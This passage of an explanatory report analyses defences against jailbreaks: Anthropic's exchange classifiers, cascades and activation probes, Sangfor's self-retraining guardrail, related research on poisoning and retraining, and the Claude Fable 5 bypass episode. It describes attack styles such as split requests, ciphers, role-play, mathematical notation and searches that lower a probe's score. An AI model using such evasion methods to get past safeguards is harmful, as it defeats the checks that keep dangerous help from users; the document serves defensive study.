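
which can be close to 1 for the disguised recipe and close to 0 for the rest. Dinan and colleagues had met the same limit in 2019 with replies that were offensive only in context.

The argument is weaker for split requests. All the parts are in the prompt, so an input classifier could in principle learn to put them together, and more examples might have helped. But there are many ways to split a request, and the developers would have had to think of them first. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that these attacks are easier to catch once the chatbot starts answering, because it often reassembles the parts in a form that resembles a cipher, and the input classifier had already learned to block ciphers. They also point out that many disguises are readable without the prompt, and for those, better training of the old output classifier might have been enough.

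### Reading both sides

The developers first replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the chatbot writes. They found that their ordinary input classifier already worked well on the whole exchange without special training.

The researchers compared the exchange classifier with a new version of the old design, with both systems set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. Paid attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier,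 so the rate per attempt was less than half as high for the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair. The old output classifier was a small model, while the exchange classifier was built from the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, so some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model and not from seeing both sides of the exchange. Testing a Haiku-sized classifier on answers alone would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

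### Escalating the suspicious exchanges

To reduce compute, the developers added a lighter classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which either blocks them or lets them through. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't disrupt the user, so the first stage can flag exchanges much more readily than a classifier working alone could.

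The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second-stage model costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

units, with 77% of that going to the first stage. Newer models and more efficient software saved even more, and the complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

In a cascade, an attack that scores low enough at the first stage never reaches the second, so the system misses any attack that the first classifier, which uses less compute, misses. If the two defences were independent, the second could still catch it. The developers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own red-teaming records.

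### Probes on the model's activations

The final system replaces the first-stage classifier with something cheaper still. As a language model reads and writes, it turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, at every one of its layers. These are normally thrown away after use. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

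The a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high z means the exchange is probably harmful. A naive Bayes spam filter calculates the same kind of sum, using words instead of activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

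Training the probe raises the problem that Sharma and colleagues had faced with unfinished answers. The label says that the exchange as a whole is harmful, but the opening of a harmful answer is often innocent. The developers first average z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight the error at each position by

weight at t = e^(z̄ₜ) ÷ (the sum of e^(z̄) over all positions)

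where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. Suppose a harmful answer has averaged scores of −2, −1 and 3 at three positions. The weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%, so the probe pays almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts nearly all the penalty on the most confident false alarm, which is the one that would have cut the user off. Probes trained this way did better than probes trained with the method from the first system.

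When the probe escalates an exchange, an external second-stage classifier reads it too, and the system combines their scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The combination worked better than either alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, and it also beat a pair of external classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all three were trained on the same data. Apparently it helps to give the second detector a different view of the conversation.

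Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly found, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, that pairing probes with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy while using little compute. They also found that probes, like other classifiers, can fail when real use differs from the training data.

### Whether a probe is harder to fool

Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible because someone typing a prompt controls the activations only indirectly, whereas a spammer could add any word with a negative weight directly to an email. To give a useful answer, the model also has to infer what the attacker wants, and that should leave some trace in the activations however the request is worded.

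But attackers can still evade probes. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a different probe on a small open Llama model. The probe caught every attack of two kinds designed to get around it, but only 65% when the attacker searched for prompts that lowered the probe's score. An attacker can easily run that search on a downloaded model. Anthropic's customers can see only whether the system blocks them, not the probe's score, so they have much less information to guide a search.

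A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a later probe that is specific to one policy as well, so developers have to train a new one when either the model or the policy changes.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

The complete system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last human test. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None of their attacks got half-detailed answers to all eight questions.

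| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

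Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published system.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from real traffic in December 2025. It includes every refused query, even harmful ones, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first published system, but its newer version of the old design already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the redesign. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions just before it. As before, scientists may be refused more often than average. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the external classifiers did.

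One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is

1 ÷ 198 = 0.005 per thousand

but a single event says little about the underlying rate. If vulnerabilities turn up at random and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the expected number μ at which seeing one or none would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05, so μ = 4.74

Dividing by 198 gives about 0.024 per thousand, nearly five times the measured rate and higher than the 0.019 measured for the old design. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So this test alone can't establish that the final system is better than the old one. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger, because the three systems that used them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that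 large between them and the old design would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Even these figures assume that attempts are independent, and they clearly aren't. Attackers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about one every 30 seconds, so most must have been small variations on earlier ones. Suppose they tried 250 distinct ideas. One worked, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 1.9% per idea, which sounds much less safe than 0.024 per thousand attempts. The 250 is invented, because the researchers don't report how many distinct approaches people tried, but that number matters more than the number of attempts. The formula also treats each attempt as a chance to find a vulnerability, when a vulnerability requires at least six successful answers.

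Hours are a better measure of effort. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours. By the reasoning applied to the first human test, this shows with 95% confidence only that finding one takes at least about 580 hours on average. The earlier prototype withstood 4,720 hours of testing, but its refusal rate was too high for any company to accept.

As in the first human test, the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on counting only attacks that got the model to answer every question. The paper's own definition requires only a majority, and the one high-risk vulnerability met it by working on at least six of the eight questions.

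Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the last two systems. It replaced four of the questions, gave attackers the old questions and their grading criteria to practise with, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low count more impressive. But the bounty didn't attract everyone who might attack. The cascade without probes held up fairly well in its bounty test, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper mentions this in a footnote and reports no comparable attack on the final system.

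### How much came from the design and how much from new data

The move from two classifiers to one shows most clearly what reduced the vulnerabilities. Both systems learned from synthetic data made with Sharma and colleagues' method, and the exchange classifier got no special training, so the drop came from the new arrangement and the larger model that read the answers. The effects of the later steps are harder to separate because the developers changed the underlying models, the software and the design together. A lack of similar data doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the probe trained on about a quarter of the available examples and adding more didn't improve it.

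Human attacks probably entered the training data too. To test the probes fairly, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red teamers whose work had "never" gone into classifier training, which implies that other red teamers' work had. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic states that it can train on attempts by participants in its bounty programme. Neither document gives the number of human attacks in the training data or their effect, so the final system can't be treated as a test of purely synthetic training. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to fit their classifiers to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red teaming.

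According to the risk report, more than 100 people a month had been attacking the classifiers since May 2025, for rewards of up to $45,000. Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak that these people and outside red teams reported, except the most recent, but the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public in that time. That is fairly good evidence that paying for attacks finds jailbreaks before they spread, though Anthropic can't count the ones people keep to themselves. It had also given less priority to checking conversations afterward with slower, more thorough classifiers, which might have found some of these.

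### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Getting past a classifier is no use to an attacker if the chatbot's answer is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions. Both attacks split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

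This damage looks like a second safeguard, but the gap between 49% and 32.3% worried the researchers. If two attacks of the same general kind can differ so much, attackers don't have to accept the damage to get past the classifier, and they can probably find a version that does less.

Later results supported this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five science benchmarks. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which stronger models are better at reading. Losses were larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in an early experiment with a longer task, the average loss was 40%. Jailbreaks still reduce performance, but the loss shrinks as models improve, and Zhu and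 colleagues advise companies not to rely on it.

Most of their 28 jailbreaks no longer got past Anthropic's classifiers. Some elaborate ciphers still got 52% to 92% of a set of harmful biology prompts past the deployed exchange classifier, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Only an automated attack achieved a high success rate with little loss of accuracy, getting 92% to 100% of the prompts through while reducing accuracy by less than 5%.

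That attack took a capable team with considerable resources, and less determined attackers may still fail. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside test from August, searched for jailbreaks that worked more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse. It found many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Claude Opus 4.8. The test covered each model together with its safeguards, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from the classifiers.

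## A guardrail retrained in production on synthetic variants of new attacks

A developer who learns of a new jailbreak often has only a few examples of it, and a classifier retrained on those alone may learn little more than their wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a language model write many variants of each new jailbreak and retraining on those. The Chinese security company Sangfor has maintained its guardrail in a similar way since April 2026, and reports that the system fixed 14 of 15 new weaknesses in two months. Nearly all the new training data is synthetic, but the language models write about failures that people have confirmed.

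### A thousand variants from one example

Peng and colleagues measured how well a defence recovers after seeing a few attacks, rather than how well it resists attacks it has never seen. They used six known kinds of jailbreak, including ciphers and conversations that escalate gradually. A language model summarised how an example worked, then imitated it for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each kind. They retrained the guard model Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and on ordinary harmless prompts.

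With one example of each kind of attack, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%, and it cut the success rate of modified versions, such as those using a different cipher, by 93.6%. The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts. Most of the benefit came from the number of imitations. Across both sets of attacks, about 12% succeeded after retraining on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3% after retraining with all the imitations.

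These results are from 2024, on models that are now old, and the test was static, even for the modified attacks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a better test, using about 16,000 prompts from the first human attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on synthetic variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the new classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. It took 30 to 40 minutes to make and one to two hours to evaluate, though releasing it could take days.

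People invented the later attacks in this test, but they had been adapting to the old classifier, and many of them had probably written prompts in both halves. The result shows that training on variants of last month's human attacks helps against this month's, provided the attackers haven't yet tried to get past the retrained classifier.

### From a confirmed failure to 4,000 examples

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), Sangfor's system for maintaining a small guard model. The model has 1.7 billion parameters, and it labels each exchange harmful or harmless and gives a reason. A round of retraining starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the guard has failed on either a jailbreak that disguises a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form or a harmful subject that it has not been trained to recognize.

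The staff find new jailbreaks in customers' reports, their own red teaming, research papers and online forums. New topics to block come mainly from customers. A bank, for example, might notice that the guardrail is letting through requests for help with gambling.

SESG also searches live traffic for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation x into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the ten most similar training examples, and calculates

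s(x) = the average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten examples

SESG treats a conversation as unusual if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples. It groups unusual conversations by similarity and sends any group of at least 30 to the staff. This could reveal a new subject that many users are asking about, but if somebody used a new jailbreak five times, those conversations would be too few to reach the staff.

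For each confirmed failure, the staff write a description and supply at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually split evenly between Chinese and English. For a new jailbreak, the models work out rules for rewriting text in that style and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. They rewrite harmless requests too, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the style. For a new subject, the models imitate the staff's examples and also write harmless requests about the same subject. In the gambling round, one harmless request was about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

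After automated checks on the labels and the variety of the examples, the deployed guard classifies each one eight times. SESG marks an example as hard if the guard gets it wrong even once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps every hard example and a sample of the easy ones:

easy examples kept = r × the number of hard examples with the same label

Here r is 0.5 for the label that the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other. The totals that Sangfor published for gambling imply 1,520 hard examples of harmful requests and 560 of harmless ones, so the new training set contained

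1,520 + 0.25 × 1,520 + 560 + 0.5 × 560 = 2,740 examples

This differs from self-training because the deployed guard helps choose the examples but doesn't label them. An attack that it confidently mistakes for harmless text counts as hard, so the attack stays in the training set with the correct label.

### When a new version goes live

SESG trains each new version from the original base model, using the data from every round so far. If a round goes badly, Sangfor can discard the result without having damaged the deployed guard. The F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, determines what happens next:

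- If the score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new examples and tries again.
- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than 5 points, the new version goes live.
- Otherwise, SESG applies a corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms, and tests the model again.

After a second failure, the staff take over. A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for the staff to confirm and describe the failure, five to generate examples, three to check them and six to train the model. The corrective stage adds about eight hours. When Sangfor's staff labelled the data and retrained the guard by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle only three or four threats a month.

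The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone notices the failure. In Facebook's terms, Sangfor has shortened the phase in which the defender prepares a response, but an attack can still go undetected for weeks.

Whether a day is fast enough depends on what the attacker wants. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid retraining may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm. Anthropic assumed in 2025 that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so blocking a jailbreak within days could interrupt the work. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for no more than one day in every five to ten. But by February 2026, it had acknowledged that fixes had taken longer than it had hoped.

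### Each round fixed one problem

Sangfor published detailed results for six of the 15 threats. The table shows F1 scores on test sets drawn mainly from its customers' traffic.

| Threat, in order of retraining | First version | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
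| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The largest improvement was on false claims about territory, where the score rose from 21.56 to 98.98. Given the size of the test set, a score of 21.56 means the guard was catching between 12% and 23% of the false claims.

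The third column is more relevant to whether the guard holds up against people who adapt. Five rounds of retraining raised the score on mathematical notation by only 11 points, and then a round aimed at it raised the score by another 28. Sangfor's method clearly improves the guard against attacks that somebody has already identified, but it does little to prepare it for new ones.

The corrective stage may make unfamiliar attacks harder to catch. When Sangfor used it in the role-play round, the guard's score rose on every threat it had already learned, but its score on mathematical notation, which was still unfamiliar, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. Such a loss occurred in only one of the two times Sangfor used the stage, but a model trained harder on old attacks could plausibly fit them too closely.

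The role-play problem also had little to do with attacks getting through. The first version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but wrongly blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. Retraining reduced the false positive rate to 1.7%. This is a valuable improvement for customers and shows that the same method can correct excessive blocking, but it is generous to count it as a defeated threat.

### Choosing which examples to keep

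Sangfor tested its selection rule by training on different parts of the new data in two rounds. The old guardrail had missed too much in the gambling round and blocked too much in the role-play round.

| New data used | Gambling: caught | Gambling: wrongly blocked | Role-play: caught | Role-play: wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 examples | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
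| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Sangfor's rule, with the two rates swapped | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Sangfor's rule | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Of the retrained versions, the guard trained only on hard examples did worst. Hard examples are the old guard's mistakes, and most of them have the same label. In the gambling round, nearly three-quarters were harmful, so a guard trained on them alone had too few harmless examples to learn from and blocked too many harmless requests. Including easy examples restores some balance and helps the guard retain what it had already learned.

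Sangfor reports that removing the easy examples lowered F1 by eight to nine points in both rounds. The role-play figure looks like a mistake, because the rates in the table imply a drop of only about five points.

The rule did about as well as using all 4,000 examples, while using 32% fewer in one round and 44% fewer in the other. Its main benefit is therefore a smaller training set, which is useful because the examples accumulate. At 15 threats every two months and 2,000 to 2,800 examples per threat, Sangfor would add roughly 200,000 examples a year, about as many as it used to train the first version.

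### The language the generators couldn't write

SESG failed on one of the 15 threats, an attack in a low-resource language (one with little text available for training language models). The models that generate Sangfor's training data are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. The new guard failed the release test twice, so it did not go live and staff took over.

As this failure shows, a developer can only retrain on variants that its language models can write well. If the protected chatbot understands a language or code better than those models can write it, attackers can exploit that gap repeatedly. In the *AdaptiveGuard* experiments, the guards also took longer to learn attacks translated into Zulu than most other attacks, even though the researchers had supplied the training examples. So part of the problem may be that a small guard understands the language poorly.

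### Updating only when the text looks unusual

AdaptiveGuard removes the person who confirms each failure. For each prompt x, it takes the guard's internal representation f(x) and measures how far it lies from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average representation for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how the representations vary, so a difference counts for less in a direction where prompts already vary a lot. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as a possible new jailbreak and updates the guard.

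This works only if harmful text looks unusual, but false claims about territory and bad advice about gas leaks look like ordinary text. In Sangfor's comparison, AdaptiveGuard never started an update for either subject, and its final F1 scores on them were 18.8 and 70.1. It did adapt to the three jailbreak techniques and finished within five points of Sangfor's final version on them.

Ordinary text can look unusual too. AdaptiveGuard's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 3.5% of the undisguised prompts in its own test. A third of the undisguised prompts were harmless, and the rest were plainly worded harmful requests. The results don't give a separate rate for the harmless ones. If that rate were also 3.5%, in traffic with 1,000 jailbreaks and a million harmless prompts, AdaptiveGuard would flag about 35,000 harmless prompts along with 955 jailbreaks. The researchers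 avoided this problem by updating the guard only on prompts they knew to be attacks. In real use, somebody would have to separate the attacks from the harmless prompts, as Sangfor's staff do when they confirm a failure.

### Updating stored knowledge instead of the model

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. A general-purpose language model compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and compares each answer with typical harmful answers in the same store. The developer can update the system just by adding an entry to the store. The system also adds entries itself when its check on answers catches an attack that its check on prompts missed.

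The prompt check caught 3.3% of attacks when its stores were empty and 80% after about 90 adversarial prompts. With full stores, the whole system caught 93.9% of attacks on one chatbot, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. The system also wrongly flagged more harmless prompts, 1.6% compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

The system almost immediately learned to catch attacks that use fixed templates, because each new one closely resembled a stored one. It did worse on two methods in which a language model keeps rewriting the attack, catching 70% to 91% of these attacks depending on the chatbot. This suggests it would also do worse against people, since they too rewrite attacks that fail.

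The automatic updates also can't learn from attacks that both checks miss, unless someone else reports them. Among jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, the prompt check missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those. Self-training has a similar problem with mistakes that a model makes confidently.

The checks also take about ten seconds per exchange and cost up to $9,000 per million exchanges. That may be acceptable for a service with few users, but ten seconds is slow for a chatbot. Chang and colleagues tested the system on old models, including GPT-3.5. Their tests included attacks aimed at the system itself, but programs generated those attacks.

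### How much Sangfor's results prove

Sangfor chose the six threats it reported in detail and built the main tests itself. It says it used harmful requests the guard had let through and harmless ones the guard had wrongly blocked. Choosing cases this way makes the first version look worse than it would on ordinary traffic and exaggerates the improvement. The selection can't have been very strict, though, since the first version caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests.

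Sangfor appears to have used the same test sets to decide whether to release each version and to report its scores. If so, every released version had to score at least 95 on its new threat, and some of the high scores may come from repeated attempts at the same test.

Three more test sets use published attack methods and contain only harmful prompts. The table shows the share of attacks caught, converted from F1 scores, for Sangfor's guard and for Qwen3Guard-8B, which Sangfor didn't retrain.

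| Published attack | Sangfor, first version | Sangfor, final version | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% | 44% |
| Role-play | 70% | 94% | 94% |
| Mathematical notation | 56% | 86% | 84% |

Sangfor's guard improved on all three sets, which is good evidence that it learned more than the style of its own customers' traffic. But it still missed 14% of the attacks in mathematical notation, which its F1 score of 92.4 makes less obvious. Qwen3Guard did about as well on two of the three sets without any retraining, though it is a larger model, so matching it with 1.7 billion parameters is still an achievement. The sets contain no harmless prompts, so they can't show which guard blocks too much.

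The comparisons on new subjects are poor evidence of the quality of rival guards. One harmful example in Sangfor's test is a question about hot pot that assumes the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 0.9 on this category, but Meta never designed it to enforce such a rule. In concept drift terms, Sangfor had changed the correct label for some messages, and the rival guards were still applying other companies' rules. Retraining is a good way to add a rule, but learning a new rule doesn't show that a guard can resist an attacker.

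SESG also handles only a single request, alone or with one answer, because most of its customers' traffic takes that form. It does not cover gradual escalation over several messages, which people used against Anthropic's prototype.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Sangfor hired nobody to attack each new version. Its guard faces real users, some of whom may try again after a refusal, but the published tests stay the same from version to version. A final score of 97 on mathematical notation means the guard still recognises the examples collected earlier, but the people who used that technique may have moved on to a variation. Sangfor could measure this by hiring people to try to get each "closed" threat past the new version and recording how many hours they needed. Until someone does, the result of 14 out of 15 measures how quickly Sangfor repairs known failures, and nobody knows how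 long the repairs last.

### Where new human attacks come from

This process depends on a supply of new attacks. Customers provide some for free, but they mostly notice content that embarrasses them or breaks their own rules rather than successful jailbreaks.

Bounties attract people who would otherwise have little reason to report a jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how many questions it worked on. It calculated that a skilled person who took 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour. It also offered rewards for attacks on classifiers it had not yet deployed, which gives developers a chance to retrain before release. To find jailbreaks that people don't report, it hired companies to watch public forums and black markets.

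Public contests can bring in many attackers at once. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants try to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Gray Swan's online community has about 15,000 members. The best performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

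Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Fewer successful attacks in a contest could therefore mean that the defences have improved or that the best attackers have left.

Some developers retrain their guards on machine-generated attacks. In *DARWIN* (2026), an automated attacker collects or invents new strategies and uses them to attack a guard, which then trains on the results before the next round. SecWest's October 2026 conference talk, *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, recommends a similar loop because real attacks arrive too rarely and unpredictably to keep a guard up to date. The talk also recommends releasing a new version of the guard only if it catches attacks as well as before and its false positives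 stay within a set limit. Machines can keep generating attacks indefinitely, but the attacks can become more alike over many rounds, as Tava found.

### Poisoned examples and forgotten ones

A system that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over its training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that tampering with just 1% of the training data in a Rapid Response system could make the classifier block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind or miss most harmful ones. Sangfor says it keeps human confirmation partly to prevent such poisoning. This protection is well worth two hours of staff time per threat, although a person who reads 30 examples may not notice a subtle problem in one of them.

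Forgetting seems easier to prevent. Because Sangfor retrains on the data from every round, its scores on earlier threats stayed above 95. Between the first and final versions, most of its scores on six general safety benchmarks rose, and none fell by more than 0.3 points. AdaptiveGuard limits forgetting by changing only a small part of the model in each update. After these updates, it scored five F1 points higher on ordinary prompts than after updates to the whole model. It blocked an average of 99% of the new attacks with the smaller updates and 100% with the full ones.

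## Claude Fable 5: a bypass, a retrained classifier and its price

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The value of this fix depends partly on how serious the bypass was, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that.

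Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in these safeguards.

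On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

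### What the classifiers learned from

Fable 5's defence against misuse for hacking has the same two stages as Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe followed by a separate language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 briefly describes how the developers built the training data. They collected harmful exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teaming systems. They gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make widespread abuse possible.

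So at least some of the training data was synthetic. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much, or whether people or models wrote the original exchanges. The Fable 5 episode can show how well a classifier trained partly on machine-generated attacks holds up, but not whether synthetic data caused its failures.

### Testing before the release

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's staff, the US and UK governments and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The table shows the main results in the system card.

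| Attackers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
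| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed |

The public bounty accounts for about 1,000 of the hours, and its participants never attacked Fable 5 itself. They also couldn't fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. By the same reasoning as for the earlier tests, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak shows with 95% confidence only that people under these restrictions would need at least about 330 hours on average to find one. The UK institute's experts, who combined manual and automated methods, got answers to individual hacking questions within a few hours.

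The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on how the term is defined. In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that outside testing organisations had found none "on long-form agentic tasks", and that the UK institute had made progress towards one. The statement three days later left out the qualification about long tasks. The institute's jailbreak worked on single questions about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In the tests of the earlier Constitutional Classifiers, attackers only had to get answers to a list of questions, so a jailbreak like that might have counted as universal if it worked on enough of them. The stricter definition makes "no universal jailbreak" a weaker claim than it was in 2025, though Anthropic has a good reason to worry more about long tasks, since an agent that carries out an attack is more dangerous than a chatbot that explains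 one.

Anthropic's target was also modest. It expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

To make the classifiers harder to bypass, Anthropic set them to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

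Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and a typical harmful request scores 0.8. A disguise that lowers the score by 0.2, to 0.6, gets the request past a threshold of 0.7 but not past one of 0.3. The same disguise could get a request that normally scores 0.4 past the lower threshold, but that request was probably harmless anyway. However, the lower threshold also blocks everything that scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including a lot of ordinary work.

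Anthropic uses this idea to distinguish three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak works only for requests inside the margin, or sometimes for ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of such behaviours.

A margin works best against disguises that lower the score a little at a time. An attack unlike anything in the training data might lower a harmful request's score from 0.8 to 0.1 in one step, and then even the lower threshold wouldn't stop it. So a large margin can make up for some gaps in the training data, but not for a tactic the classifier doesn't recognise at all.

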